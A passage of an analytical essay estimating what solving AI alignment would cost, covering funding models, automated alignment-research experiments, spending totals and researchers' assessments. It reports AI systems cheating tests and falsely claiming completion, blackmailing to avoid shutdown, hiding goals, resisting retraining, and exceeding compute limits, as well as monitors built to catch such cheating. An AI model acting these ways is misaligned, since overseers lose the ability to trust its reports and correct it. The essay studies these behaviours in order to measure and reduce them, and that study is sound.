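Another reader noticed that, under the defaults, the megaproject fails more often than the tool's small-scale misalignment project. This can't happen on a cost curve, where a larger budget never lowers the chance of success. The team agreed and expected to update the examples. It had meant the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but its members could not agree on the values. Rethink Priorities later described the defaults as team members' best guesses, which users shouldn't treat as authoritative. The 3% is therefore better evidence of how sceptical some analysts are about what money can achieve than of what alignment costs.

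### Spending before AGI arrives

Part of that scepticism concerns time, which Jones's model simplifies by fixing the date of the risk. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) make the date uncertain. They model a single funder with $4 billion who divides it between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

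Research and influence combine into a quantity called preparedness, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l sets the steepness. In threshold terms, this is a bell-shaped distribution over the preparedness that a solution requires. Users set the difficulty by choosing l and the chance of success if AGI arrived that same year. The table gives the inputs for three levels of difficulty, with the average share of the funder's capital that the best plan spends each year until 2030. The ranges in the bottom row reflect different figures in different passages of the article.

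| Difficulty | Chance if AGI came at once | Steepness l | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

If alignment is harder, funders should spend faster when AGI is close and slower when it is far off. The chance of success rises sharply only in the middle of the curve. A funder who can reach the middle in time should spend quickly, while one who will remain on the flat left part does better to spend steadily and let the rest of the money grow. Every plan in the table has a higher spending rate than that of funders at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% a year.

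To reach even odds from a present chance of p, the funder needs ln((1 − p)/p)/l more units of preparedness. That is 5.5 units in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one. The hard case requires about 12 times as many units as the easy one, but it can cost far more than 12 times as much, because the model assumes that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. If research were the only input and none of it went out of date, producing 12 times as much research over the same period would cost about 3,500 times as much money. At an unchanged annual budget, it would take 12 times as long and cost 12 times as much. The cost of alignment in the model therefore depends on the rate of spending.

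These diminishing returns also make the distribution wider in dollars than in preparedness. In the same simplified version of the medium case, raising the chance from 50% to 90% takes twice the preparedness but ten times the annual spending. Under an exponential distribution, it would take 3.3 times the spending.

The full model gives a rough cost curve because Cook and Corlouer varied the funder's starting capital. Their measure of success was 9% with $400 million, 32% with $4 billion and 67% with $40 billion. Interpolating between these results on a log scale puts 50% at about $13 billion. The measure is a probability that they discount by 2% a year for other dangers, and the capital earns interest before the funder spends it, so these figures aren't exact values of F. They are still much higher than those from the reconstruction of Dickens's distribution, which gives 10% for $4 billion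 and 30% for $40 billion.

Some of the optimism arises because users are told to ignore worlds in which AGI goes well or badly whatever anyone does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it goes well regardless and a 30% chance that it goes badly regardless. The overall chance of success with $4 billion is then 36%, of which the funder's money and past work account for only 16 percentage points. Leaving out those worlds doesn't change the best timing of spending, but it matters when comparing alignment with other uses of the money.

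Cook chose the inputs himself and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant rate of spending was 4–6% a year. The capital was also uncertain. He derived the $4 billion from a $32 billion fortune, just over half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of the article's publication.

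### OpenAI's four-year pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

The pledge implied a rough ceiling on cost. OpenAI said success wasn't guaranteed, but the plan made sense only if there was a fair chance that the budget would cover D and the slowest chain of work would take less than four years. The budget was a share of existing computing power, so it would not grow as the company bought more. If that computing power were worth $5 billion, a made-up figure, the team's share would be $1 billion, the bottom of Dickens's range.

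Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised 20%. The episode provides almost no evidence about D, because the team apparently never had the full budget to spend. It is better evidence about how much is actually invested, since a forecast that counts pledges as investment will overstate the chance of success.

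### How the shape changes the recommended budget

The models above differ in so many inputs that comparing their recommendations can't show the effect of the cost distribution's shape alone. In the next table, the median cost is always $100 billion and the funder commits the whole budget in advance. The best budget is the one at which an extra dollar adds exactly a dollar of expected value.

| Value of success | Exponential | Exponential with unknown scale | Log-uniform, $1 billion–10 trillion |
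|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | nothing | $11 billion |
| $1 trillion | $279 billion | $216 billion | $109 billion |
| $10 trillion | $612 billion | $900 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $944 billion | $3.1 trillion | $10 trillion |

The three budgets are within a factor of two for a solution worth $10 trillion, but differ by more than a factor of ten for one worth $100 trillion. Under the exponential curve, each tenfold increase in the value of success adds $332 billion to the budget, because the curve assigns almost no probability to higher costs. Under the log-uniform prior, the budget grows in proportion to the value until it reaches the ceiling. The choice of shape therefore matters most at high values of success, and estimates of what a solution to alignment is worth are often $100 trillion or more.

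At the other end of the table, only the log-uniform prior justifies any spending, because only it gives a small budget a good chance of success. In Jones's baseline, too, a solution is worth less than the median cost.

Funders can also pay as they go and stop once someone finds a solution. When they should give up then depends on the shape of the cost distribution. Suppose success is worth $1 trillion. Under the exponential distribution, past failure doesn't change the chance that the next dollar produces a solution, so a funder who was right to start should never give up. If its scale is unknown, the funder should give up after $900 billion. Under the log-uniform prior, the funder should give up after about $280 billion, and there is a 39% chance of spending that much without finding a solution.

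## How AI systems that do alignment research change the cost

Once AI systems do part of the research, how much a dollar buys depends on when a funder spends it. These budgets are calculated as if that amount were constant. Solving alignment may take as many experiments and arguments as before, while the price of each one falls from year to year. A distribution in dollars therefore needs to specify when the money is spent, because $10 billion might buy far more research in 2029 than in 2026.

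A distribution in person-years has a similar problem. If AI systems do nine tenths of a project that would take people 100,000 person-years, people work only 10,000 person-years, although the project is the same size. An analyst can avoid this problem by measuring the work in the person-years it would take without AI help, and estimating the price separately.

### Automatable and other work

Let W be the total work in those units and c the cost of a human person-year. AI systems can do a share s of the work, at a fraction k of what people would charge for it. The total cost is then

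D = c × W × (1 − s) + c × W × s × k.

As k falls towards zero, the total approaches c × W × (1 − s), the cost of the work that only people can do. The same arithmetic gives Amdahl's law, the limit on how much faster a program can run when engineers speed up only part of it.

The table uses the upper end of Dearnaley's central estimate for the cost without AI help, which is 100,000 person-years at $500,000 each, or $50 billion. The shares of the work that AI could automate are invented.

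| Automatable share | AI work at 1/10 of the human price | At 1/100 | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $27.5 billion | $25.3 billion | $25 billion |
| 80% | $14 billion | $10.4 billion | $10 billion |
| 95% | $7.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 99% | $5.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |

If AI systems can do 80% of the work, the first tenfold fall in the price of their work saves $36 billion and the second saves only $3.6 billion. After both, human work makes up 96% of the total cost. The values in the last column differ by up to a factor of 50, although every row assumes the same amount of work. Uncertainty about how much of the work AI can do can therefore widen a distribution over dollar costs, even for an analyst who knows exactly how much work alignment needs.

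People also have to check what AI systems produce. If checking takes 5% as much human time as doing the work, it adds $2 billion to the 80% row and almost $2.5 billion to the 99% row. The total in the 99% row therefore can't fall below about $3 billion, however cheap AI becomes.

### Experiments on problems with a score

AI systems can most easily take over research when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave one such problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a much weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

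Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour each, their labour cost about $16,800. On those assumptions, the agents achieved a much better score for a similar amount of money.

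The methods that AI agents developed in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) transferred unevenly to tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. They tested only that idea, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may not be fundamental. But if researchers have to rediscover methods for each new model, the cost of this work recurs.

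In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) next studied ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
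| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States a known falsehood under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
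| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing |

Four agents began by surveying the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one failure for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five tests, and the agents shared their findings. The score on each test was

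share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any test fails to improve. A monitor blocked methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers, and the evaluator disqualified those that clearly harmed general ability.

Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

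For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, and the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so much of that difference comes from the weaker human entries.

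Agents did about as well in the 30 runs that started from a human idea as in the 30 that didn't. On these problems, people seem to add little once the tests exist, but they still have to choose the failures and make sure the tests measure them.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for running the model, compared with $150 for a researcher. The $4 excludes the graphics processors, while the $22 in the earlier experiment includes computing, so comparing the two doesn't show that the price fell. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five agents, overtaking the best human idea took 32 agent-hours and $128 in fees. One human idea cost up to $1,200.

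Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio is a poor guide to D because Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covers only the ten failures. Production training must also address other failures, such as political bias. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

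Chen and colleagues caution that test scores are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use, and that they didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training. Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them. Others may appear only when a system works for days at a time. If each trial took two days instead of half an hour, the same number of trials would take about 100 times as long, and much of the saving could disappear.

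### Experiments on open questions

Agents did much worse when no program could score the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas of language models and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate computing budget. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

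The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the human researchers', but dropped them after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the graders later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

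A bigger budget would probably not have helped, since neither agent used half of its credit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same ways. This kind of work belongs in the human share of the cost formula until AI systems get better at it, however cheap they are.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team plans to test newer models, so this estimate of what agents can't do may soon be out of date. The team also doesn't know how much of AI development depends on open questions rather than on improving a known score. The same uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how much of alignment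 research can be automated.

### Whether the savings reach the hard part

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the research into empirical, conceptual and direct work. Empirical work is designing and running experiments once people have decided what to aim for. Conceptual work is deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which includes designing tests. Direct work is making particular systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data. He expects empirical work to be easy to automate because it needs nearly the same skills as AI research in general. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress.

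Under this division, Chen's agents did empirical and direct work, while people did the conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that automating conceptual work well would nearly solve alignment, because the same systems could then work out how to automate the rest safely. The human share in the formula could therefore stay large for years and then shrink very quickly.

Anthropic is hopeful that agents could run enough cheap experiments to get the results an expert would get through judgement. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing the solutions would have. Progress on problems with a clear score could also help with problems that lack one. If agents found a method that let weak supervisors train strong models in many fields, researchers could use it to train agents to judge work that has no clear score. Anthropic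 accepts that most alignment problems are much less neat than the one it chose.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the sceptical case. It argues that alignment research depends on tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Training an agent to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make errors unlike human ones, or support their conclusions with arguments that nobody can follow.

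Agents built on the same model may also share the same mistakes, which makes their results hard to combine. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%.

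In most fields, later work exposes errors in research, but developers of a dangerous AI system might release it before anyone finds an error in the alignment research. Cheap AI labour could therefore reduce how much people spend before they believe they have solved alignment, without reducing the cost of solving it.

Bowkis and colleagues make this argument even for agents that aren't trying to sabotage the research. The further question of whether people can trust the agents at all came up in a discussion of Martin's ten-level scale. Martin had drawn a curve in which research costs rise faster at higher levels of difficulty, and a reader objected that AI help could flatten it. For example, training with AI feedback seems much more complex than training with human ratings, but it may be hardly any harder for a company to carry out because AI does part of the work.

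Martin replied that his curve excludes substantial AI help by definition. It shows the cost of making AI safe enough for certain high-impact tasks, and automating alignment research is one of those tasks. He conceded that this makes the curve unrealistic. With AI help, he argued, the real difficulty is that of aligning the system that does the research. If a level 4 method can align a system capable of level 6 research, the real difficulty is level 4. The reader suggested that automation might at worst turn an exponential rise in cost into a linear one, and at best keep the required human effort flat.

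If Martin's argument is right, D could be much lower, but only if people can tell that the helper is aligned and that its research is sound. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Bowkis and colleagues cite higher rates on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can spot false claims on these tasks because they know in advance that no solution exists.

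The experiments support the optimists on problems where people have a score they trust, but give them much less support on other problems. Neither side has shown whether skill at scored problems leads to reliable judgement on the rest. An analyst who is unsure should spread probability over a wide range of values for the share of the research that AI can automate, including low ones.

### How far a dollar range could shift

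*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms all contributed. For open models, after removing the effect of hardware prices, the paper estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price about threefold a year. This threefold rate may be safer to project, because competition can cut profit margins only so far.

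The next table shows how many times cheaper alignment would become after three years at each rate if AI and human work cost the same at the start and the automatable share doesn't change.

| Automatable share | Price falls threefold a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 21 | 56 | 91 |
| 100% | 27 | 125 | 1,000 |

If AI could do all the work and its price fell tenfold a year for three years, a range of $1 billion to $1 trillion would become $1 million to $1 billion. If AI could do only 80% of the work, the new range would be about $200 million to $200 billion, and how fast the price fell would hardly matter. In the log-uniform example, $10 billion had a 33% chance of being enough. After three years of fivefold annual price falls, that chance would be 43% if AI could do half the work, 56% if it could do 80%, and 92% if it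 could do 99%.

These trends apply to a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were getting bigger and doing more reasoning. If alignment research always needed the best model available, and the price of an agent-hour followed that trend, an hour that costs $4 now would cost $108 after three years at the low rate and more than $23,000 at the high one. A better model would do more in an hour, so the cost of a given piece of research might still fall.

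AI systems that lower the cost of alignment research may also reduce the time available for it. In *AI #193*, thezvi quotes an amended stock-offering document in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If AI also speeds up the development of dangerous systems, slow work that only people can do is less likely to finish before those systems arrive.

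A funder who expects prices to keep falling has a reason to pay for that human work first and leave the automatable experiments until they are cheaper. Cotton-Barratt likewise sees little need to rush to automate empirical research, which he expects to come with general AI progress. He gives higher priority to specifying what those experiments should measure.

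## Evidence that could narrow the distribution

The most readily available evidence about the cost of alignment is that people have spent money on it and haven't solved it. The more they have spent, the more of the distribution this rules out.

### Spending so far

Published spending figures count different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020. The overview's own count covers research on existential and similar risks from advanced AI, so it leaves out much of the work that makes current products behave better. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* put spending in late 2024 at $100–200 million a year.

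Figures for individual funders are available for 2025 and 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* collects philanthropic budgets, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts one fund's grants by what the recipients work on. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives the fund's size in dollars. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports a large grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

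| Funder | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million | 2025 | The 86% of its $34 million in grants that went to work on AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | 2026, planned | Planned grants |
| Longview | Over $60 million | 2025 | Money it directed, more than twice the 2024 figure |
| Longview | About $354 million | 2026, projected | Twice the growth of its running total in the first half of the year |
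| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 2026, planned | Donations, possibly including other causes |
| UK Alignment Project | $34 million | Total available in February 2026 | Alignment research only, with 60 projects in the first round |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | One grant | Redwood Research alone |

None of these rows includes what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. Headcount gives a rough estimate of spending across the whole field, including those teams. McAleese estimates that there are 600 technical safety researchers, so if each costs $500,000 a year, the total is about $300 million a year. That total overlaps with the table because grants pay some of the researchers' salaries.

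The cumulative total is even less certain. Steady growth between the 2017 and late-2024 figures would give a total of about $435 million for those eight years. Adding the 2025 and 2026 figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and Macroscopic brings the total to about $1 billion. That sum combines figures based on different definitions, includes money that funders only plan to give, and leaves out company budgets and most of Coefficient Giving's recent grants. At $500,000 per person-year, Dearnaley's central count of 10,000 person-years comes to $5 billion, and his highest count of 27,000 comes to $13.5 billion.

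The next table applies each total to the log-uniform prior from $1 billion to $1 trillion.

| Spent without success | Probability ruled out | New median | Width of the remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0% | $32 billion | 1,000-fold |
| $5 billion | 23% | $71 billion | 200-fold |
| $13.5 billion | 38% | $116 billion | 74-fold |

Even the highest total leaves a range almost two orders of magnitude wide. The evidence is weaker still if most of the money funded variations on a few ideas, as in Wu's model.

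Future spending could narrow the distribution further. Stan writes that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic's took place in November 2026. If a tenth of that $40 billion went to alignment research each year for five years, total spending would rise from $5 billion to $25 billion. If alignment were still unsolved, that would rule out another 30% of the remaining probability.

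Continued failure to solve alignment can't be evidence that solving it is cheap, and until spending is much higher, such failure can't help an analyst choose between estimates of $50 billion and $500 billion.

### Martin's ten levels

Partial results could help with that choice, because researchers might make different discoveries if the problem is cheap to solve than if it is expensive. But partial results are harder to interpret than a total cost. The first $5 billion of research might produce much the same results whether the rest costs $20 billion or $500 billion, which is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's warning about partial progress.

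An analyst therefore needs to know what to expect at each level of difficulty. Martin's ten-level scale is the most detailed attempt to describe this. The table's second column follows *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, and the third draws partly on the examples in his follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024).

| Level | What is enough to align powerful AI | What people should observe |
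|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without harmful goals | Larger models keep following the commonsense meaning of instructions |
| 2 | Careful human ratings in many situations | Models make visible mistakes, and better ratings fix them |
| 3 | Ratings from AI models as well as people | Mistakes remain in unusual cases until AI ratings cover them |
| 4 | Methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided | Models behave well when someone can check, and deceive when nobody can check soon |
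| 5 | The same methods, improved by AI research assistants | The same deception, in forms that people can't catch without the assistants' research |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings | Models pass every test of behaviour, but inspection finds hidden long-term goals |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous models that people can still contain | Models also evade inspection and resist retraining |
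| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Methods that work on weaker models suddenly fail on a stronger one |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI | Deep-learning systems stay misaligned whatever developers change |
| 10 | Nothing | No method works on a superintelligent system |

At the first three levels, alignment is like a high-stakes version of ordinary debugging. Martin's example is an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing time and download unauthorised software. It did not try to hide this. Its developers had rewarded it for completing research but left resource limits out of the reward, so Martin expects more careful training to solve the problem.

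For level 4 he imagines an assistant that predicts the effects of economic policy better than any expert. A user asks whether a policy will raise the budget deficit. The true answer is yes, but the user would prefer no, and nobody can check for years. The assistant says no, because it has always earned high ratings by being honest only when someone could check. At level 6 a model would answer truthfully, since a lie would eventually be discovered and spoil its plans.

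Models at level 1 and level 6 could produce the same results on behavioural tests. Good results should therefore move probability from the levels in between towards both ends, which could leave a distribution with two peaks. One of Martin's four example curves has this shape, and he attributes it to some alignment researchers.

Martin wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet seen failures of level 4 or above outside experiments. In the nearest case, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a long-term goal above everything else, and the model gave the answers most likely to get it deployed. Martin considers this limited evidence about difficulty because the researchers constructed the situation and left out many of the safeguards a developer would use.

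He expects the cost of progress to rise faster at higher levels, where the methods are more elaborate. Researchers also can't yet produce the failures these methods are meant to prevent, so they must use simplified models that may be unrepresentative. Checking whether a method works also becomes more expensive. At low levels a good score on a test of truthfulness may be enough, while at high levels even long, realistic simulations combined with internal inspection could give false confidence.

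Martin doesn't put dollar figures on the levels. If level 2 costs $1 billion in total and each further level triples that, level 5 costs $27 billion and level 8 costs $729 billion, so the scale covers most of Dickens's range. If each level only doubles the total, level 8 costs $64 billion. An analyst who was certain about the level would still need to know how fast costs rise to estimate the total.

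### A worked update

Suppose the field has spent $5 billion, which leaves a log-uniform prior over the total cost from $5 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers take a training method designed for models whose work people can check and apply it unchanged to a model whose work people can't check unaided. They later find out whether the model behaved honestly.

The analyst first states how likely the method would be to work if the true cost fell in each band. The likelihoods here are invented. The analyst then multiplies each band's probability by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the updated probabilities sum to one.

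| Total cost | Before the test | Chance that the method works | Probability if it works | Probability if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5–10 billion | 13% | 60% | 31% | 7% |
| $10–100 billion | 43.5% | 30% | 52% | 41% |
| $100 billion–1 trillion | 43.5% | 10% | 17% | 52% |

For the lowest band, the product is 0.13 × 0.6 = 0.078. The three products sum to 0.252, so success raises that band's probability from 13% to 0.078/0.252, or 31%. The median cost then falls from $71 billion to about $23 billion. Failure would raise the median only to about $111 billion, because the analyst already expected the method to fail.

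Suppose that a chatbot passes a safety test its developer trained it to pass, and that the chance of this was 90% in every cost band. Updating multiplies each band's probability by 0.9 and then divides it by 0.9, so the distribution doesn't change. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so even a surprising result, with a 1% chance in every band, would leave the distribution unchanged.

An apparently successful result can even point to a higher cost. The first test assumed that researchers would learn for certain whether the method had worked. Suppose instead that some failures look like successes. None do in the cheapest band, but 20% do in the middle band and 60% in the most expensive one, where models are better at hiding their faults. The chances of apparent success are then 60%, 44% and 64%, respectively, and observing one raises the probability of the most expensive band from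 43.5% to 51%.

### Leike's and Hubinger's assessments

Many cited results from 2025 and 2026 come from developers' tests of their own models. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, considers automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the target model misbehave. A third model judges the conversation.

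In early 2025 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote an internal memo because he was worried about the effects of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results. OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tasks. Audit results improved a great deal over the following months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

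Leike puts most weight on how simple the successful methods were. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, his colleagues made some extra training examples, exercises and data for scoring answers. The rate of this behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, the model also became less misaligned, which is some evidence against the possibility that models improved only because they recognised the tests.

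These results are strong evidence against the fear that reinforcement learning would make models deceptive faster than developers could correct them. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Leike writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the tasks of this kind for which they have reliable answers, so their methods had nothing to improve. If that's right, the result reflects a poor choice of test tasks and shouldn't raise estimates of the research cost by much.

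Leike is still more optimistic than ever, because he thinks people only need to align a model that is as good as they are at alignment research. People could read that model's work, and it could then try to align superintelligence. The simple methods that worked in 2025 are more relevant to aligning such a model than to aligning superintelligence directly.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger looks at many of the same results but asks whether they test the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. He lists the difficulties researchers had predicted and checks which have appeared.

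| Predicted difficulty | What Hubinger had observed by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| People can't judge the work of a system smarter than they are | Not yet encountered, since people can still understand models' work by reading it |
| Learning to predict text makes a model misaligned | Looks increasingly unlikely, even after models grew much larger |
| Training brings out a misaligned character the model learned from text | Encountered, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
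| Training on long-term goals creates a model that seeks power | Hardly encountered, because developers had done little of this training |

In early 2024 he gave the third difficulty a 10–15% chance of being catastrophic and the fourth 20–25%. The misaligned models he had seen since often wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning, but he expects this to change. A weak model can play a fictional villain more successfully than it can imitate a real superintelligence. As models improve, training may favour the superintelligent character, which would hide its aims far better. He also sees early signs that models are learning to tell when they are being tested.

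Hubinger therefore expects good results from current models whether alignment takes a little research or a lot, so they barely change his estimate. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that today's models do provide evidence on the hard parts, because they show that an intelligent system need not pursue a goal ruthlessly. This is a reasonable point against anyone who expected intelligence alone to produce such behaviour, but Hubinger's main worry is about a kind of training that developers have barely begun.

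Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He cited the observation that AI systems were starting to improve themselves faster than the company had expected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at about the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer. Both statements are partly about time. Faster AI progress makes alignment research less likely to finish before a deadline, but doesn't by itself make the research more expensive.

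Other researchers have moved much further towards optimism. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He points out that AI has improved smoothly, so developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. If he's right, level 8, where methods fail suddenly, becomes less likely. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

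If new evidence alone moved Dalrymple from 45% to 6.5%, he must consider that evidence about 12 times as likely if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does. Hubinger lowered his estimate for text prediction from 5–10% to 1–5%, which gives a ratio of less than three at the midpoints. The two ratios aren't directly comparable because the estimates concern different events. Either change may also partly reflect a correction to earlier reasoning.

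### Incidents and unreadable reasoning in 2026

Suppose a developer shelves a planned release because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task during internal tests.

The decision fits both optimistic and pessimistic views of the cost. An optimist can point out that the developer found the problem before release, as one would expect at Martin's lower levels, and a pessimist can reply that the developer's existing methods failed on a more capable model. Knowing how the developer dealt with the problem in its next model would be more informative. A small change to the training data that also worked in situations outside the tests would favour lower costs, while repeated attempts that only moved the misbehaviour somewhere less visible would favour higher ones.

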